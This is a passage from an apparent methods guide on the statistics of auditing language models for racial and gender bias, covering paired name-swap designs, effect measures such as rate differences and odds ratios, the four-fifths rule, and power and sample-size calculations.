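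Whether to include these sources of uncertainty depends on the claim. An employer who always uses one prompt needs to know how the model behaves with that prompt, so variation between wordings is irrelevant. A claim about how the model treats applicants in general requires several wordings, and a claim about white and Black applicants requires several names per group.

### Different signals of the same group

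An auditor can also signal race without a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue: first names, an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", earlier conversations by real users from each group, and questions rewritten in African American Vernacular English. Three models answered questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex.

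Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with no cue, and then correlated these changes across questions. For Black users, the changes from names and from explicit statements correlated at about 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect at about 0.49. Three lists of names with little overlap, each with 50 names for every combination of race and sex, agreed at 0.99.

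That last figure may not show that 50 names are enough, because Black and white names also correlated with each other at about 0.99. Every name appeared in an added line beginning "User name is", so much of the shared change may come from the line itself rather than from race. Correlating the differences between the Black and white versions of each question would better test whether two cues agree about race.

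Comparing groups avoids this problem, except for dialect, where the white version was the original question. For each of the nine combinations of a model and a type of advice, Tonneau and colleagues checked whether two cues pointed in opposite directions with confidence intervals that did not overlap. This happened in eight of the nine combinations for race and in eight for gender. For race, a single cue disagreed with the majority 32 percent of the time. The majority is not necessarily right, but an auditor who chose a different cue could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

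One reason may be that models often fail to detect the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race and allowed "unknown" as an answer, it identified users with Black names as Black in only 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list. Gaebler and colleagues had found matches above 90 percent in most cases, so a check in one audit does not carry over to another. The cues also change other things. OLMo2-7B never identified the dialect users as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, so it was probably responding to the style of the sentences.

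Kinds of cue are not a random sample from a larger population, so an average over them has no clear meaning. Tonneau and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the results for each cue separately, along with their range.

Their audit contains 14.8 million prompts, but they come from 185 descriptions of symptoms, 100 job profiles and 197 legal situations, combined with different names, cities and phrasings. Those 482 situations limit what the audit can establish about advice in general, so confidence intervals that resample individual prompts would be far too narrow.

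### Choosing an analysis

The simplest sound analysis reduces each case to one number, s1 − s0, and treats the N numbers as the data. The standard error of their mean is their standard deviation divided by √N. The auditor does not need to estimate the floor, because the scatter of these numbers already includes the noise from the draws and the variation in δ.

This method assumes that the cases are independent. If four cases share a job posting, as in Gao and colleagues' audit, the auditor can average their results into one number per posting. If the numbers are roughly normally distributed, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval rises from 1.96 with many cases to 2.26 with ten and 2.57 with six.

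A bootstrap over cases repeatedly picks N cases at random with replacement, keeping all the draws from each chosen case together. The spread of the results gives the interval. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and also works for measures such as the average δ², but it needs enough cases to represent the population. In a typical audit with ten cases, the interval would be about 18 percent narrower than the one based on the adjusted multiplier, and with six cases about 30 percent narrower. If no case shows any difference, every resample gives zero and the interval has zero width.

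A mixed-effects model analyses every draw at once and gives each case and name its own random term:

log odds of yes = intercept + effect × condition + case level + case effect × condition + name level

The log odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The "case level" allows for some résumés being stronger than others, and the "case effect" allows for the name mattering more for some résumés. Auditors sometimes omit the case effect, which amounts to assuming that the name shifts the log odds equally for every résumé. When that assumption is false, the model's standard error is too small.

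A mixed model can handle cases and names together, even when every name appears on many résumés and every résumé carries many names. Resampling cases alone would miss the uncertainty from names. But the model usually assumes normally distributed random terms, which may fit badly when most decisions are unanimous, as they were in Bellibatlu and colleagues' reruns.

A mixed model also cannot precisely estimate the variation between names from two names per group. It may estimate that variation as zero and so omit it from the standard error. Similarly, with Żatuchin's five versions of the gift question, 35 percent of bootstrap samples gave an estimated variance of zero between prompts.

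Many analysts instead run an ordinary regression with *clustered* standard errors, which allow observations in the same cluster to be related. The choice of cluster is easy to get wrong. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, 2019) examines trials that pair similar villages and treat one village in each pair. Researchers commonly included a separate intercept for each pair but clustered by village, which makes a 5 percent test give false positives up to 16.5 percent of the time. When de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar reran 371 published regressions with the pair as the cluster, the number of significant effects fell by a third.

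The equivalent mistake in a model audit is to treat "résumé 12 as Emily" and "résumé 12 as Lakisha" as separate clusters. The whole case, with both names and all its draws, should be one cluster.

Clustered standard errors also fail when there are few clusters. In one of Żatuchin's comparisons, Gemini named an average of 11.3 brands when asked for a gift for a husband or boyfriend, and 12.9 for a wife or girlfriend. A regression on the 40 answers gave p = 0.089. But the answers covered only four kinds of recipient, and an exact test that reassigned those four to the two groups gave p = 0.67.

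### Swapping labels

Tests that swap labels need no standard error formula, but the hypothesis they test depends on what the auditor swaps. Shuffling labels within each case's 2R draws, as described earlier, tests only whether the name affects any case in the audit. This test works even with one case, given enough draws.

A significant result does not show that the name has an average effect in a wider population. In the audit of ten résumés with 100 draws each, a name effect that was positive for some applicants and negative for others would often produce a significant average by chance. The name would matter for those ten résumés, but the direction of the average effect might reverse with another ten.

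To test for an average effect across a population, the auditor can swap the two labels for a whole case at a time, which reverses the sign of s1 − s0. This assumes that if there is no average effect, positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely. To test whether an effect extends beyond the chosen names, the auditor can instead reassign whole names to the two groups. With few units there are only a few possible arrangements, which limits how small the p-value can be:

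| Number of units | Smallest p: swapping labels for whole cases | Smallest p: reassigning names, this many per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

An audit needs at least six cases, or four names per group, before the corresponding test can reach significance at the 5 percent level. At these minimums, the result is significant only if every case points in the same direction, or every name in one group does better than every name in the other.

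### Sharing random numbers

In the earlier example of a shared seed, giving both versions of a résumé the same random number cut the discordant pairs from 38 to 10 percent. The variance of the difference within a pair is the discordant rate minus δ², which is 0.01 here, so the variance falls from 0.37 to 0.09. About a quarter as many draws would give the same precision for that résumé.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show that using this method to compare two models on the same questions leaves the average difference in scores unchanged and reduces the variance of that difference by twice the covariance between the two scores. If the only possible answers are two single tokens, a suitable sampler always reduces the variance. All the discordant pairs for a case then go in the same direction, so an auditor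 who sees both directions for one case knows that the sharing of draws has failed.

In tests on computer-science questions, sharing random numbers between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with 40 percent fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75 percent for more similar models and essentially zero for very different ones. Two prompts that differ only in a name should produce similar probabilities, so the method should suit them. An auditor who can read the probabilities directly does not need it, so it is most useful when a service accepts a seed but hides the probabilities, or when the answer is slightly longer than one token.

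With long answers, the random numbers in a pair of runs can become misaligned. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. If a vaccine prevents one infection, the simulation does not draw random numbers for that person's recovery and contacts, so every later event gets a different number than it would have without the vaccine. The same can happen when a model writes one extra word in its reasoning or an agent makes one extra call.

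In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) recommends tying each random number to a particular run and step, so that an extra call does not shift the numbers for later steps. The two versions may still produce different words. A common sampler divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per possible token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token where the random number lands. If the new name makes a token near the start of the line slightly more likely, all the later boundaries move, and the same random number can land on a different token.

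Mahale's simulation compared two sets of probabilities over 32 tokens, with 18 percent of the probability shifted between tokens. Drawing from both sets with the same random number gave the same token 41 percent of the time. The best possible method raised this to 82 percent, but it needs both sets of probabilities at every step. The simulations used artificial probabilities, so these figures do not predict how often paired draws from a real language model would match.

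*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) concludes from an economic simulation that sharing a seed helps only when the two outcomes are positively correlated, and that with no correlation it does no better or worse than independent runs. An auditor can therefore try it without much risk, provided that each case has its own seed. If every case uses the same seed, the random draw affects all of them together and its effect no longer averages out. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) measured this with multiple-choice questions. When Qwen2.5-7B used one seed for all the questions in a run, its shares of A, B, C and D answers varied between runs 11.8 times as much as they would have with independent answers. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03.

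Sharing seeds also changes the analysis. An auditor who shuffles labels should swap them only between the two draws with the same seed. The earlier estimate of δ² assumes independent draws, so it would subtract too much noise and make the effects look smaller than they are. Reducing each case to s1 − s0 still works unchanged.

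## Effect sizes for yes-or-no decisions and ratings

An auditor could report GPT-3.5-turbo's treatment of Black names as a gap of 2.12 percentage points or as a ratio of 2.15 to 1 against them. Both figures come from the same 24,024 pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit. The ratio sounds much more severe than the gap, so readers need to know what each one measures.

### Four measures from one set of pairs

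That audit had 953 pairs in which only the white name got a yes (b) and 443 in which only the Black name did (c). Together with the overall yes rate of 91 percent, these counts imply yes rates of about 92.1 percent for the white names and 89.9 percent for the Black names. The *odds* of a yes are its probability divided by the probability of a no. The odds ratios below have the white name in the numerator, so a value above 1 means that the white name did better.

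| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | (c − b) / N | −2.12 points | How many fewer applicants in 100 get a yes under the Black name? |
| Ratio of selection rates | 89.9 / 92.1 | 0.98 | What share of the white names' yes rate do the Black names get? |
| Conditional odds ratio | b / c | 2.15 | By what factor do the odds differ for the same applicant? |
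| Marginal odds ratio | (92.1 / 7.9) / (89.9 / 10.1) | about 1.3 | By what factor do the odds differ between the two groups as a whole? |

The white names were 1.02 times as likely as the Black names to get an interview, though a reader who sees 2.15 may conclude that they were more than twice as likely. The 2.15 describes only the 1,396 discordant pairs, in which about two applicants lost an interview under the Black name for every one who gained one. It would be the same if the model had produced 43 discordant pairs in one direction and 20 in the other, but the gap would then be only 0.1 points.

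The difference is incomplete too, because it leaves out the starting rate. A drop of 2.12 percentage points from 92.1 percent reduces an applicant's chance of an interview only slightly, but the same drop from 4 percent would reduce it by more than half.

Which model looks worse can also depend on whether the models are compared by ratio or by gap. Gemma-4-31B favoured the Black names in 354 discordant pairs and the white names in 193, a ratio of 1.83. For Llama-3.1-8B the counts were 2,183 and 1,460, a ratio of 1.50. But Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-4-31B, so on balance it changed the outcome for more than four times as many applicants.

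### Why the two odds ratios differ

With separate draws under each name, dividing one case's probability of a type b pair, p0(1 − p1), by its probability of a type c pair, p1(1 − p0), gives:

[p0 / (1 − p0)] / [p1 / (1 − p1)]

This is the odds ratio for that case. For the résumé that the model accepts 80 percent of the time as Emily Walsh and 70 percent as Lakisha Washington, it is 0.24/0.14, or 1.71. If the name changes the odds by the same factor for every résumé, b/c estimates that factor for the whole audit, even if the résumés differ in strength.

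The interpretation of b/c depends on the sampling. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, where almost every p0 and p1 is 0 or 1. No applicant in their audit had her odds divided by 2.15, so b/c is best read as the number of interviews lost for each one gained. Shared random numbers also break the link between b/c and an applicant's odds. Emily Walsh's résumé would then never produce a type c pair, so b/c would be infinite.

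The marginal odds ratio uses only the two overall yes rates, and it is usually closer to 1. Take the earlier pool in which the model accepts half the résumés 90 percent of the time and half 10 percent of the time, and suppose a new name halves every applicant's odds. The probabilities fall to 81.8 and 5.3 percent, and the overall rate falls from 50 to 43.5 percent. The overall odds therefore fall from 1 to 0.77, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2. (The match with GPT-3.5-turbo's figure is a coincidence.)

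The calculation is correct. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give weights that make the overall difference an average of the subgroup differences, and do the same for the ratio of rates. They prove that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio. In the example, the two groups lose 8.2 and 4.7 points, and the average of those losses is exactly the overall loss of 6.5 points. An auditor who reports an odds ratio should therefore say whether it is conditional or marginal, and should not compare one audit's b/c with another's marginal odds ratio.

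### The same shift at different base rates

The *base rate* is the yes rate under the reference condition. The table shows how a name that halves the odds of a yes affects three kinds of case. Halving the odds lowers the log odds by 0.69, whatever the base rate.

| Yes rate, condition 0 | Yes rate, condition 1 | Difference | Decisions changed in 10,000 | Ratio of yes rates | Ratio of no rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
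| 2% | 1.0% | −1.0 points | 99 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 points | 1,667 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −4.5 points | 452 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

The difference in acceptance rates depends heavily on which cases the auditor picks. Suppose an audit contains 900 strong résumés that the model accepts 99 percent of the time and 100 borderline ones that it accepts half the time. Halving the odds of acceptance lowers the acceptance rate by about 1 percentage point for the strong résumés and 16.7 points for the borderline ones, for an average effect of −2.5 points. With 100 strong résumés and 900 borderline ones, the average effect for the same model would be −15.1 points. An auditor who writes clear-cut cases, perhaps because experts agree on the right answer, can end up with an average that barely reflects a large effect on borderline applicants.

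The remedy is to include borderline cases and report the effect separately for each level of case strength. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) do this for mortgage applications in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They built 1,500 pairs that differ only in the applicant's name and estimated the racial gap within each band of credit scores, both in the approval rate and in the margin between the logits of "approve" and "deny". The margin can reveal a shift in easy cases even when no decision changes. Their models showed parity on both measures.

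Credit scores make good bands because the auditor knows them before the model answers. Sorting cases by the model's own answers is riskier. If a model accepts each résumé with probability one half and ignores the name, the résumés that happened to get a yes as Emily Walsh have a yes rate of 100 percent under that name and 50 percent under the other. The auditor would find a 50-point effect that does not exist. The auditor can avoid this by using some reference draws only for sorting.

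### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a ratio of selection rates comes from US employment law, in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on selection procedures (EEOC, 2024). If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group, federal enforcement agencies generally treat that as evidence of *adverse impact*, a disproportionate effect on a race, sex or ethnic group.

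The rule is a convention with exceptions. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC asked the White House's regulatory office on October 16, 2026 to review a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the guidelines, which probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Existing obligations generally stay in force until the rule takes effect. Withdrawing the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, which comes from the Civil Rights Act itself.

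Because the threshold is a fraction of the higher rate, it allows a larger gap when that rate is higher: 19 points at 95 percent, but only 0.4 points at 2 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio of 0.98 is far above the threshold. Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.80 points, accepted about 25 percent of applicants. If that figure averages the two sexes, the yes rates were roughly 27.9 percent for women and 22.1 percent for men, and the ratio is 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold. The same gap centred on GPT-3.5-turbo's yes rate of 91 percent would give a ratio of 0.94.

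An auditor shouldn't present a ratio from paired cases as a four-fifths test. The rule compares the selection rates of real groups of applicants, who may differ in qualifications, while the paired audit holds qualifications fixed. Gaebler and colleagues calculated the legal ratio from the unaltered applications in their Texas data, and the result depended on the cut-off for selection. When only a rating of 5 counted as selection, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the selection rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, particularly at the highest cut-off.

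### The case for ratios and the case for differences

The case for ratios is strongest when yes decisions are rare. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 paper, the callback rates were 9.65 percent for white-sounding names and 6.45 percent for Black-sounding names, a difference of only 3.2 points. But an applicant with a white-sounding name needed about 10 applications for each callback, while one with a Black-sounding name needed 15 or 16. The ratio describes this extra effort better than the difference.

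Odds ratios also arguably carry over better from one set of cases to another. If a name lowers the logit gap between "yes" and "no" by the same amount in every file, the odds ratio is the same for easy and borderline cases, while the difference varies as in the table above. An equal shift in every file is a reasonable starting assumption for a one-word answer, but auditors should check it, since a model may react to a name only in certain jobs. The odds ratio also changes with temperature, because the software divides the gap by T. A drop of 0.6 in the gap gives an odds ratio of 1.8 at T = 1 and 20 at T = 0.2.

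Another weakness of ratios of rates is that they depend on which outcome the auditor counts. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the Black names 2 percent fewer acceptances, or about 27 percent more rejections. A vendor could publish the first figure and a critic the second, and both would be correct. The difference in rates is 2.12 percentage points whichever outcome the auditor counts.

Supporters of differences also argue that decisions are what affect people, and a difference counts decisions. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) shows that the same treatment can give readers a different impression depending on whether its effect is reported in absolute or relative terms. It argues that only the difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline, both within subgroups and in the whole population. An earlier version of the work in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for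 Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked decisions by the share of the model's reasoning that protected attributes accounted for, and the ranking performed worse than chance. A protected attribute can strongly influence the model's reasoning about an applicant who is far above the threshold without changing her result. The paper therefore recommends ranking decisions by how far they shift when the attribute changes.

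For an audit of decisions, the difference in yes rates is the better headline figure, because it averages correctly over cases and converts directly into a number of people affected. It depends on the base rate, so it is worth publishing the two yes rates beside it. Readers can use them to calculate the ratio of yes rates, the ratio of no rates and the marginal odds ratio.

### Ratings

When a model scores applicants from 1 to 5, the simplest effect size is the mean paired difference in scale points. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rate 12 invented résumés under 40 names. Résumés with Black names scored an average of 0.047 points higher than those with white names, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. If no rating moved by more than one point, changing a white name to a Black one would raise 47 more ratings than it lowered per 1,000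 résumés.

The importance of such a shift depends on the employer's cut-off. If the cut-off is 4, a move from 3 to 4 gets someone an interview, but someone who moves from 4 to 5 would have had one anyway. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the same models for yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2, on a base rate of 56 percent. The small advantage in ratings did not appear in the decisions. An auditor who knows the cut-off should also apply it to the ratings and report the difference in selection rates.

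Researchers often divide the mean difference by a standard deviation, so that they can compare scales of different lengths or models that use a scale differently. The choice of standard deviation matters a great deal. Gaebler and colleagues divide by the estimated spread of ratings in the population of applications. Some analysts of paired data divide instead by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which depends on the number of draws:

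standard deviation of paired differences = √(variance of δ + 2 × noise variance / R)

Here δ is the difference between a case's two average ratings, and the noise variance is the variance of single draws around those averages. Suppose a name raises ratings by 0.05 points on average, and the standard deviations are 0.1 for δ, 0.5 for single draws around their averages, and 1 for average ratings across cases.

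| Draws per condition (R) | Mean difference | Divided by spread of paired differences | Divided by spread of ratings across cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The model treats applicants identically in every row. The third column goes from negligible to nearly medium only because the auditor took more draws, using the usual conventions of 0.2 for a small effect and 0.5 for a medium one. Such values cannot be compared between audits with different numbers of draws or different temperatures. The spread of ratings across cases is a steadier divisor, but a set of very similar résumés has a small spread, which makes the same shift look larger. The auditor should always give the difference in scale points and state the divisor.

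Taking a mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Subtracting the share of pairs scored lower under condition 1 from the share scored higher avoids that assumption. The net lean in the triage audit discussed earlier was this kind of measure. For a yes-or-no decision, the measure equals (c − b) / N. But it ignores the size of each change. If a name raises 100 of 1,000 ratings by one point and lowers 40 by three points, the share measure is +6 percentage points, while the mean difference is −0.02.

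Averaging repeated draws is a problem here too. Averaging 20 draws breaks nearly all the ties, so even a tiny consistent shift can make most pairs count as "higher". The auditor can avoid this by comparing every draw under one name with every draw under the other, within the same case, and averaging the results of those comparisons.

Żatuchin recommends a related measure, *Cliff's delta*, because the number of brands in an answer cannot fall below zero and is often skewed, which makes the usual standardised difference misleading. The auditor compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other, then subtracts the share of comparisons in which the first group's value is lower from the share in which it is higher. This suits repeated answers to a single prompt, but across many cases it ignores the pairing. For example, if a model spreads its ratings evenly from 1 to 4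 under one name and gives every résumé one point more under the other, the paired measure is +100 percentage points. Cliff's delta is only 0.44, because a strong résumé under the first name still gets a higher rating than a weak one under the second. Żatuchin's thresholds would call that a medium effect, even though every résumé was rated higher under the second name.

### Reporting the result

A usable report gives the signed estimate with its interval, the yes rate under each condition, the counts b and c, and the number of decisions that would change in use. A report on GPT-3.5-turbo could read: "Changing a white name to a Black name lowered the yes rate from about 92.1 to 89.9 percent, a difference of −2.12 points (95 percent interval −2.43 to −1.82). Only the white name got a yes in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the Black name did in 443. Among 10,000 similar applicants, this would mean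 about 212 fewer interviews."

The 212 is a net figure. In 10,000 pairs, about 397 applicants would get an interview only under the white name and about 184 only under the Black one, though some of those flips may be noise.

An employer's applicants may be stronger or weaker than the audit's. If the auditor has estimated the effect at each level of case strength, they can multiply each estimate by the number of real applicants at that level and add up the results. For the name that halves the odds, 8,000 strong applicants would lose about 78 interviews and 2,000 borderline applicants about 333, or roughly 410 in all. Without this adjustment, the audit with 900 strong résumés and 100 borderline ones would have predicted a loss of about 255 interviews for the same 10,000 people.

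## How many cases an audit needs

Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs, so they were almost certain to detect GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points. With 200 pairs, the same gap would have been statistically significant only about one time in four. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a stated size. Auditors usually aim for 80 percent power at a 5 percent significance level, which would have required about 1,000 pairs for this gap.

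*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written for a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to check the number of test items in advance with a power analysis, and to balance items and trials against the budget.

### The formula for paired cases

Let D be the average directional effect that the auditor wants to detect, and let F be the expected flip rate, known in the sample-size literature as the *discordance rate*. With one draw per condition, the estimated effect is (c − b) / N. If the true effect is zero, its standard error is √(F/N). The estimate is significant when it is at least 1.96 of these standard errors from zero.

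If the true effect is D, the estimates from repeated audits scatter around D with a slightly smaller standard error, √((F − D²)/N). In a normal distribution, 80 percent of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80 percent of audits to pass the significance threshold, D must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

D = 1.96 √(F/N) + 0.84 √((F − D²)/N)

Solving for N gives the number of pairs:

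N = [1.96 √F + 0.84 √(F − D²)]² / D²

Suppose the discordance rate is 8.7 percent, the floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the effect is two percentage points. The two terms in the bracket are then 0.578 and 0.248, so N is 0.826² / 0.0004, or about 1,700 pairs. About 148 of those pairs would be discordant, with an expected split of roughly 91 to 57.

D² is usually much smaller than F, so N is close to 7.85 × F / D². Doubling the discordance rate F doubles the number of pairs N, and halving the effect D quadruples it. The table gives the number of pairs needed for 80 percent power. The highest discordance rate in the table is the floor of Phi-3 mini, the noisiest model in the same study.

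| Design | Effect of 1 point | Effect of 2 points | Effect of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, discordance 8.7% | 6,800 pairs | 1,700 pairs | 270 pairs |
| Paired, discordance 13.6% | 10,700 pairs | 2,700 pairs | 420 pairs |
| Paired, discordance 23.7% | 18,600 pairs | 4,650 pairs | 740 pairs |
| Separate samples, yes rate near 50% | 39,200 cases per condition | 9,800 cases per condition | 1,570 cases per condition |

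For a two-point effect, the first paired audit takes 3,400 model calls and the audit with separate samples takes 19,600.

An auditor with a fixed number of cases can solve the formula for the *minimum detectable effect*. At 80 percent power, this is about 2.8 × √(F/N), where F is the discordance rate and N is the number of pairs. With 500 pairs and a discordance rate of 8.7 percent, it is 3.7 percentage points.

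D should be the smallest effect the auditor would not want to miss, which may be smaller than the effect they expect. Two points is a sensible choice for hiring, since Kline and colleagues found a gap of that size among large US employers.

F is harder to choose, but it cannot be lower than the effect, as explained earlier. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives an upper limit for two tests on the same patients, which is the rate at which the results would differ if they were unrelated. If a model's yes rate is near 50 percent under both names, that limit is 50 percent, and a paired audit needs as many pairs as an audit with separate samples needs cases per condition. If the yes rate is near 90 percent, the limit is 18 percent, which means about 3,500 pairs for a two-point effect. An auditor who knows only the yes rate can plan for the worst case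 by setting F to the upper limit.

### Using the formula in practice

Standard software can calculate the number of cases, but it takes different inputs. The *power pairedproportions* command in Stata, a commercial statistics package, takes the expected shares of the two kinds of discordant pair, 3.35 and 5.35 percent in the main example. It can instead take the two yes rates and the correlation between paired answers, but that correlation is hard to guess accurately enough. With yes rates near 50 percent, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the share of discordant pairs from 5 to 10 percent and doubles the number of cases needed.

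*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that users of the free program G*Power enter the share of discordant pairs and an odds ratio. In the main example, these are 0.087 and 5.35/3.35, or 1.6. The paper uses a one-sided test because its hypothesis has a direction, which would reduce the number of pairs in the main example from 1,700 to about 1,340. But a two-sided test is safer, because an auditor who tested only for gaps against Black names would have missed all nine of the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit that favoured those names.

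Anyone doing the calculation by hand should make sure 0.84 is positive. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, which used the same formula to plan a comparison of two screening tools, lists it as −0.84. Using the negative value in the main example would reduce the sample from 1,700 pairs to about 270 and the power from 80 percent to 20 percent.

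### When few pairs are discordant

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when few pairs are discordant. With four discordant pairs, the exact version of McNemar's test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125. This is the probability, 2 × (1/2)⁴, that all four pairs favour the same name when each is equally likely to favour either. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that this is why their pilot with four vignettes could not have detected an effect of any size.

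The lowest possible p-value is 0.063 with five discordant pairs and 0.031 with six, the same limits as for swapping the labels of whole cases. An audit therefore needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 5 percent level. The required split becomes less extreme as the number grows:

| Discordant pairs | Least uneven significant split | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
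| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 0.035 |
| 25 | 18 to 7 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 0.035 |

The mid-p test gives p = 0.031 with five discordant pairs, all in the same direction. The plain chi-squared test gives p = 0.046 with only four, although chance alone would produce that pattern in one of eight audits with four discordant pairs. An auditor with so few discordant pairs shouldn't rely on the chi-squared test.

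The exact test is conservative, so it needs somewhat more cases. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how many pairs each version of the test needs for 80 percent power, averaged over 15 combinations of base rate and association within pairs. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points, the exact test needed 49 pairs and the mid-p test 43. For 15 points, they needed 113 and 104. Fagerland and colleagues warn against planning a study from these averages, since the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the particular situation. In the main example, the exact test would need roughly 100 more pairs than the 1,700.

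### Why a small pilot is an unsafe guide

The discordance rate is the one input that an auditor can't choose. Vuolo and colleagues, who based their power calculations on an audit of how misdemeanor arrest records affect hiring, say the shares of concordant and discordant pairs are difficult to determine in advance. An auditor can estimate them with a pilot, but the estimates can be badly wrong if the pilot is small.

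In Bellibatlu and colleagues' first pass, four vignettes gave a floor of 13.6 percent, which implies about 2,700 pairs for a two-point effect. The 95 percent interval for that floor ran from 6.3 to 20.9 percent, which implies between 1,200 and 4,100 pairs. Sixteen vignettes gave a floor of 8.7 percent, which implies 1,700 pairs, but even their interval of 5.6 to 11.7 percent leaves a range from 1,100 to 2,300.

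The first estimate was probably too high, and following it would only have wasted money. An estimate that is too low is worse because it leaves the audit underpowered. Suppose a pilot of four more clear-cut vignettes had given a floor of 4 percent. The auditor would have planned for about 780 pairs, and if the true rate was 8.7 percent, the audit would have had 47 percent power.

More draws on the same four vignettes would not have helped much, so a pilot, like the audit itself, should use many cases with a few draws each. It should also cover both conditions, because the reference floor alone can understate the discordance rate.

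The auditor can also correct a poor guess of the discordance rate during the audit. Suppose the plan was for 780 pairs, but only 26 of the first 300 (8.7 percent) are discordant, so the auditor extends the audit to 1,700 pairs. This is safe if the auditor looks only at the total b + c and not at the split. When the name has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to fall either way, however many there are, so the total gives no information about the direction. Medical researchers call this *blinded* re-estimation. But extending an audit because b and c look almost significantly different raises the false positive rate.

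### Twenty-five discordant pairs

Bellibatlu and colleagues illustrate sizing with a target of 25 expected discordant pairs. The number of cases is then 25 divided by the floor, which is 184 at 13.6 percent and 289 at 8.7 percent. They say explicitly that these are expected counts and not power calculations. The two methods move in opposite directions as the noise increases:

| Discordance rate | Cases for 25 expected discordant pairs | Cases for 80% power, effect of 2 points |
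|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (escalate to intensive care) | 1,125 | 430 |
| 8.7% (all six actions) | 289 | 1,700 |
| 13.6% (first four vignettes) | 184 | 2,700 |
| 17.9% (advise caution with controlled substances) | 140 | 3,500 |

A noisy model produces 25 discordant pairs from few cases, but most of those pairs come from noise, which hides the effect. With 289 cases and a discordance rate of 8.7 percent, an audit has only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a two-point effect. The same audit has 80 percent power to detect an effect of about 4.8 points, where roughly 77 percent of the discordant pairs would fall on one side.

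The 430 cases in the top row are an optimistic estimate because they assume a discordance rate of 2.2 percent, which is the floor under one condition. If the two-point effect fell on patients whom the agent would otherwise never send to intensive care, the discordance rate would be about 4.2 percent, and the audit would need about 820 cases.

A target count is still useful as a minimum. With fewer than six expected discordant pairs, which at a discordance rate of 8.7 percent means fewer than 69 cases, the exact test often cannot reach significance.

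### Checking a published power claim

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty state that 50 vignettes for each combination of field and swap type give 80 percent power to detect a flip rate of at least 10 percent. They test whether the flip rate exceeds a baseline of 5 percent using an exact binomial calculation, so readers can check the claim.

The power calculation starts with the number of flips needed for significance. If the true rate is 5 percent, the probability of five or more flips in 50 is 0.104 and the probability of six or more is 0.038, so a significant result needs at least six flips. If the true rate is 10 percent, the probability of six or more flips is 0.384, so the power is about 38 percent, not 80 percent.

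An audit with 50 vignettes reaches 80 percent power only if the true flip rate is at least a little over 15 percent. Detecting a rate of 10 percent with the same power would take about 170 vignettes. These figures are optimistic because they assume a single test at the 5 percent level. Basu and Chakraborty corrected for 330 tests, which lowers the power of each one.

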